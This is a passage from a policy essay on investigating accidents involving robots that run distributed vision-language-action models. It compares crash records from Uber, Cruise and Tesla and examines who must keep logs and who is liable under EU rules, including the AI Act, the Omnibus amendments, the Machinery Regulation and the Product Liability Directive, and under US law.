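It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main claims about the car's design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The jury could have accepted both claims without believing that anyone hid anything. But Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly on the ground that evidence about the data had prejudiced the jury. In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside (Insurance Journal, 2026). Curley,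 in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), reported in November that Tesla was urging an appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash.

### What would be different with a distributed VLA?

| | Uber | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful record | Labels, predicted paths and video of the safety driver | Nine-camera video and staff messages | Autopilot snapshot |
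| Who held it | Uber, with overlapping motion data in Volvo's units | Cruise | Tesla, and the police without knowing it |
| Who could read it | The NTSB, using a playback that Uber supplied | Cruise, and later Exponent using Cruise's software | Tesla, and later the plaintiffs' experts |
| What changed afterwards | Uber's software and its use of Volvo's braking | Permit suspended, recall, new managers, compliance programme | Damages, still under appeal |

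Uber's repairs were the most specific, because investigators could identify the entry in the timeline where the system went wrong. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also brakes as hard as its limit allows even if a collision is unavoidable, and Volvo's emergency braking stays available. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

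A VLA's log might contain the images, the features and the movements, but it would not contain a timeline of labels like this one, with "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds and "unknown object" at 1.5. Investigators would have to find the equivalent error by rerunning the model with changed inputs, and the developers might only be able to fix it by changing the training data.

Second copies of evidence matter even more in a distributed system. Volvo's recorders supported Uber's account of the car's motion, and the computer in police storage contradicted Tesla's account of its servers. Similarly, if a cloud host claims that it never received decision D7, investigators could check that claim against a signed receipt on the robot, provided the robot has kept it. If the robot deletes its local records after uploading them, as the Tesla did, the cloud host has the only copy.

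The first hours after an accident also need a written procedure. If someone restarts the arm that hit the glass, it may download a new action head and overwrite version 1.4, which the investigators need to reproduce the movement. It would be safer to disconnect the robot from the network, copy its storage before switching it on again, and tell every other company involved to stop deleting data. Outsiders may be unable to recover lost data later. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

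### Staged accidents

In a staged accident, unlike a real crash, the correct conclusion is known, so researchers can measure how often investigators get it wrong. RoboTIPS, the research project behind the ethical black box, has staged accidents, including one with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. Investigators receive data from the recorder and accounts from people playing witnesses, and have to deal with any conflicts between them.

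The same approach would suit the glass collision. A laboratory could stage it with a plastic cup and a deliberately delayed cloud feature, then give several teams the witnesses' accounts and different versions of the log. One team might get the full log, another a log without feature ages, and a third only the robot's half of the records. If the first team finds the delay and the third blames the action head, that would show that the other half of the records is worth keeping because it helps investigators find the cause.

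## Who must keep the records, and who answers for the harm?

A full log of the glass collision is of little use to an injured person if nobody had to keep it or hand it over. Suppose the arm clears tables in a hotel's breakfast room, and a shard of the broken glass cuts a guest's hand. Up to seven parties had some influence on the movement:

| Party | What it controls | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
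| Robot maker | Arm, onboard software, speed limits | How the arm moved, which action head ran, what tests it passed before sale |
| Model provider | The backbone's parameters and updates | How it trained and tested each version |
| Integrator | Choice of model, permitted feature age, layout of the workspace | The settings at handover |
| Hotel (operator) | Where and when the arm runs, staff training | Instructions to staff, footage from its own cameras |
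| Cloud host | Servers, software, deletion of records | When the image tokens arrived and which version processed them |
| Network company | The connection | Delays and outages, but usually not the content |
| Remote reviewer's employer | Staffing and the reviewer's screen | What the reviewer saw and answered |

One company may fill several of these roles. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers, deployers and cloud companies share the responsibility, and that none of them can make an agent reliable alone. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, that accountability requires clear boundaries of responsibility. EU law assigns most of these responsibilities to the company that sells the robot.

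### When is a robot's AI high-risk?

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and the management of workers. Under Article 6(1), AI is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under a safety law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body before sale.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, here the hotel, which must also assign trained people to oversee the system. Article 14 requires a design that lets those people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

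Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision about them, but only if the system falls under Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An arm's path across a table is hardly such a decision, so the guest could not use Article 86 to ask why the arm hit the glass.

The arm's VLA may not be high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that AI serving only automation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The robot maker could argue that a separate, certified force limiter keeps the VLA's errors harmless. The guest's injury would be evidence against this, but the VLA would still be high-risk only if it also required an outside assessment. For machine learning in machinery, EU law requires that assessment only where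 the learned system itself performs a safety function. Leaving safety to a simple certified sensor is good engineering, but it may also exempt the maker from the high-risk logging duties.

### What the Omnibus moved and what it left behind

The Omnibus also changed what happens when a robot's AI is high-risk because the robot is a machine. The Act's duties on logs, oversight and explanation no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus specifies which parts of the AI Act they have to reflect:

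| AI Act article | Duty | On the list for machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs | Yes |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | Yes |
| 19 | Provider keeps its logs | Yes |
| 25 | Provider and suppliers agree in writing on information and technical access | No |
| 26 | Deployer keeps its logs and assigns trained overseers | No |
| 86 | Explanation for affected people | No, but it never covered this group |

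*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendments, describes the protection as moved, not dropped. That is fair for the robot maker's own duties, but a distributed VLA also depends on its suppliers and its operator, and the list omits the articles that cover them. Without Article 25, the cloud host has no statutory duty to share its records, so the robot maker has to negotiate access. Without Article 26, the hotel may delete its part of the log whenever its other obligations allow.

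Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die when AI with a safety function fails, and investigators must be able to trace such failures. How much weaker the new arrangement is depends on requirements the Commission has yet to adopt.

Some robots remain directly under the AI Act. A surgical robot is a medical device, and the Omnibus kept medical devices directly under the Act, so the Act's duties will apply to its high-risk AI from 2 August 2028. Software that assigns warehouse tasks to people according to their behaviour falls under Annex III, where the duties apply from 2 December 2027. A type of system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a robot's cloud backbone changes every month, companies and authorities could easily disagree about which update ends the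 exemption. Private owners of household robots have no deployer duties under the Act.

### Recording duties for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has its own recording rules, which apply from 20 January 2027. Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. Both kinds of record are only for demonstrating to a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules, so the regulation gives the guest no right to see them.

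These duties fit a distributed VLA badly. A machine has to identify the safety-relevant software "installed on it", which includes action head 1.4 if safe operation depends on it, but backbone 3.2 is installed on somebody else's server. The one-year rule covers safety systems, so it probably applies to the entry "safety software: no change" but not to the feature age of 400 milliseconds. A maker whose model stops learning before sale could also argue that nothing in the robot is self-evolving.

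The regulation also requires that a lost or fluctuating network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Where relevant, autonomous machines must give operators a comprehensible explanation of what they are going to do and why. A sentence of generated reasoning might seem to satisfy this requirement even if it had no influence on the movement, because the regulation sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful.

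Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comment. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft covers how companies choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions must explain. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a new user. An investigator needs records of both kinds, for example that a cloud feature arrived late and that the glass had been moved.

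Once the EU has officially referenced such a standard under the AI Act, a robot maker's high-risk AI will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements if the maker follows it, until machinery standards replace that standard. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2022, defines separate levels of transparency for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot can therefore rate highly for investigators, who get a detailed log, and poorly for a hotel guest, who gets nothing.

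### Suing over a defective robot

The guest's best way to get the records is to claim compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, as is true of the cloud backbone.

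The robot maker is liable for a defective robot and for a defective component that it integrated or allowed others to connect. The component's manufacturer is also liable, and the guest can claim the full amount from either. The hotel's mistakes do not reduce what the maker owes the guest, though the maker may be able to recover part of it from the hotel under national law.

If the hotel connects a cloud planner that the robot maker never approved, the planner is outside the maker's control. If the change is substantial and creates a new hazard, whoever made the change and put the altered robot into service counts as its manufacturer. Otherwise the hotel is not liable under the directive, but it may be liable for negligence under national law, for instance if it ran the arm too fast among guests. The directive covers the guest's injury but not the damage to the glass, because the hotel used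 the glass only for business.

The guest must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form, rather than just as 32 tokens of 2,176 numbers each. The defendant can also obtain evidence from her, such as a video on her phone, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

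The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the guest shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

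### If the cloud host has deleted D7

Suppose the maker first sold this robot in September 2028, its AI is high-risk, and the guest cuts her hand on 1 March 2029. Different people can then ask for different records:

| Who asks | Whom | For what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | Robot maker | Safety software versions, data on safety decisions, AI logs | Only to check that the robot meets the rules |
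| Guest | Robot maker or cloud host, if she sues them | Any relevant evidence they have | Needs a plausible claim in court |
| Guest | Hotel | Images that show her, under data protection law | Other people's privacy |
| Hotel | Robot maker | Data the arm generated, under the EU's Data Act | Probably excludes features computed by the backbone |
| Robot maker | Cloud host | The record of decision D7 | Whatever their contract provides |

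If the guest knew at once about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, she has until 1 March 2032 to sue. A maker that keeps its AI logs for only six months could delete them on 1 September 2029. The data on safety decisions could be deleted on 1 March 2030, two years before her deadline. The cloud host may have deleted D7 within a month, since the duty to keep logs falls on the provider of the high-risk system and covers only logs under its control.

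The guest can still lose the case if the record has been deleted, because the host can argue that a record it no longer has is not "at its disposal" and so it has not failed to disclose anything. The directive's recitals extend the presumption about safety rules to products that lack a legally required means of logging. But this robot had a recorder, and somebody erased what another machine recorded. No court has yet interpreted these provisions, and national rules on destroyed evidence may lead to different results in different countries.

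She may still succeed with the robot's half of the log. It shows that the arm was using features 400 milliseconds old, although the robot already had an image of the glass in its new place. If the maker had tested the arm only with features up to 200 milliseconds old, an expert could testify that a defect was likely. That testimony and the technical complexity would be enough for a court to presume a defect. The missing record would then hurt the maker, which would have to rebut the presumption without it.

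The companies would also need D7 for their own dispute. A component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design. The cloud host could argue that the backbone processed frame 0 correctly and that the robot should have rejected such an old feature. The signed receipts on the robot would support this argument, but the host has deleted its own proof. A maker that has paid the guest and wants the host to reimburse it needs evidence that the host ran the wrong version. Both companies would benefit from a contract that requires them to keep every record of an injury until the deadline for claims.

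### "Not for safety-critical use"

Contracts can also assign responsibility before any harm occurs. Google DeepMind bans safety-critical uses of Gemini Robotics ER 2, including uses in healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read broadly, the ban covers almost any robot arm that works near people or breakable objects.

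If the hotel's arm used ER 2 as its planner, Google could cite the restriction in a dispute with the robot maker. It could argue that the maker broke the terms of use and should bear the loss, and that Google never offered the model for this purpose.

The restriction would not settle the guest's claim. She never agreed to the terms, and under the directive no contract can exclude or limit a company's liability towards an injured person. A court assessing a defect must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use as well as its instructions. Google DeepMind says ER 2 can halt a humanoid when people come near, so use around people is easy to foresee. But a maker that ignored a clear warning and added no independent safety system would have trouble blaming the planner.

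Under the AI Act, a similar clause can also free a provider from having to share information. If somebody turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use beforehand. A warning meant to discourage dangerous uses can therefore leave the companies that ignore it, and anyone they injure, with less information.

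A robot maker that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that company. If a start-up with 20 employees supplied the defective VLA under such a contract, the guest could still sue either company, but a robot maker that had paid her could not recover the money from the start-up.

### Recorders in cars and the position in the United States

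Some vehicle rules already require records that robot rules leave unspecified. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder for events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. An investigator must be able to tell which software version was running at each event. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new types of automated car since January 2026, also requires data about the vehicle and its surroundings from around the time of a collision.

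A recorder built to the UN rule would help establish whether a person or the software was in control. It would not explain the glass collision, because it records times only to the nearest second and the arm took 0.4 seconds from image to impact. The Chinese approach of saving more data around a collision would suit robots better, provided the signal to save also reaches the cloud.

In the United States, no general federal law requires a recorder in a robot arm. The federal rule on event data recorders does not require them even in cars, but specifies what they must store if a manufacturer installs them. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, but the Act does not cover robots.

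An injured American would usually sue under state law and seek the log through the court. A company must preserve the log once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so routine deletion before then is normally lawful. If the company later loses electronic records through carelessness, a federal court can order measures to make up for the disadvantage to the other side. The court can also tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. This standard is hard to meet, as the Tesla case showed. The EU's presumption for undisclosed evidence does not depend on intent, but it may not cover evidence that no longer exists.

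### Should recorders be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory recorders is that voluntary recording puts careful companies at a disadvantage. If a guest sues, a maker that stores every feature age has to disclose them, while a competitor that stores none has nothing to disclose. The EU's presumptions offset some of the competitor's advantage, but only after someone is injured and sues. A common minimum recording requirement would remove that advantage and let authorities compare accidents across makers.

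Industry's main objection is cost. DIGITALEUROPE, a European technology trade association, estimates in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery out of the AI Act's main regime saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure concerns duplicate compliance work, so it doesn't show that recorders are expensive.

Storage costs would depend on what the law required. At Temel's estimate of 70 to 175 megabytes an hour, three years of structured records from one robot working 250 eight-hour shifts a year would need between 420 gigabytes and about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Adding ComVLA's 32 image tokens per step would bring the total to roughly 30 terabytes. Most makers could therefore afford to keep times, versions and identifiers for three years, but having to keep every image token would burden a small maker.

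Privacy is a stronger objection, because a recorder in a breakfast room also records guests and staff who were not involved in any accident. The Machinery Regulation reserves its records for the authorities. This keeps employers from using the regulation to justify monitoring staff, but it also prevents the injured guest from seeing the records. A rule could instead give her access to the recording of the seconds around her own accident.

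Companies also worry about their trade secrets, because a competitor could use a log of inputs and outputs to help imitate a model. The directive already lets courts restrict who sees confidential evidence, and an independent expert could rerun the backbone on the host's servers without taking a copy. The concern justifies limiting access to the records, but it hardly justifies letting companies delete them.

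A retention duty that binds only the robot maker would not have saved the cloud's record of D7, however long the retention period. The duty has to cover every company that runs part of the model, or at least require the maker to buy only from hosts that agree to keep their records as long as the maker keeps its own.
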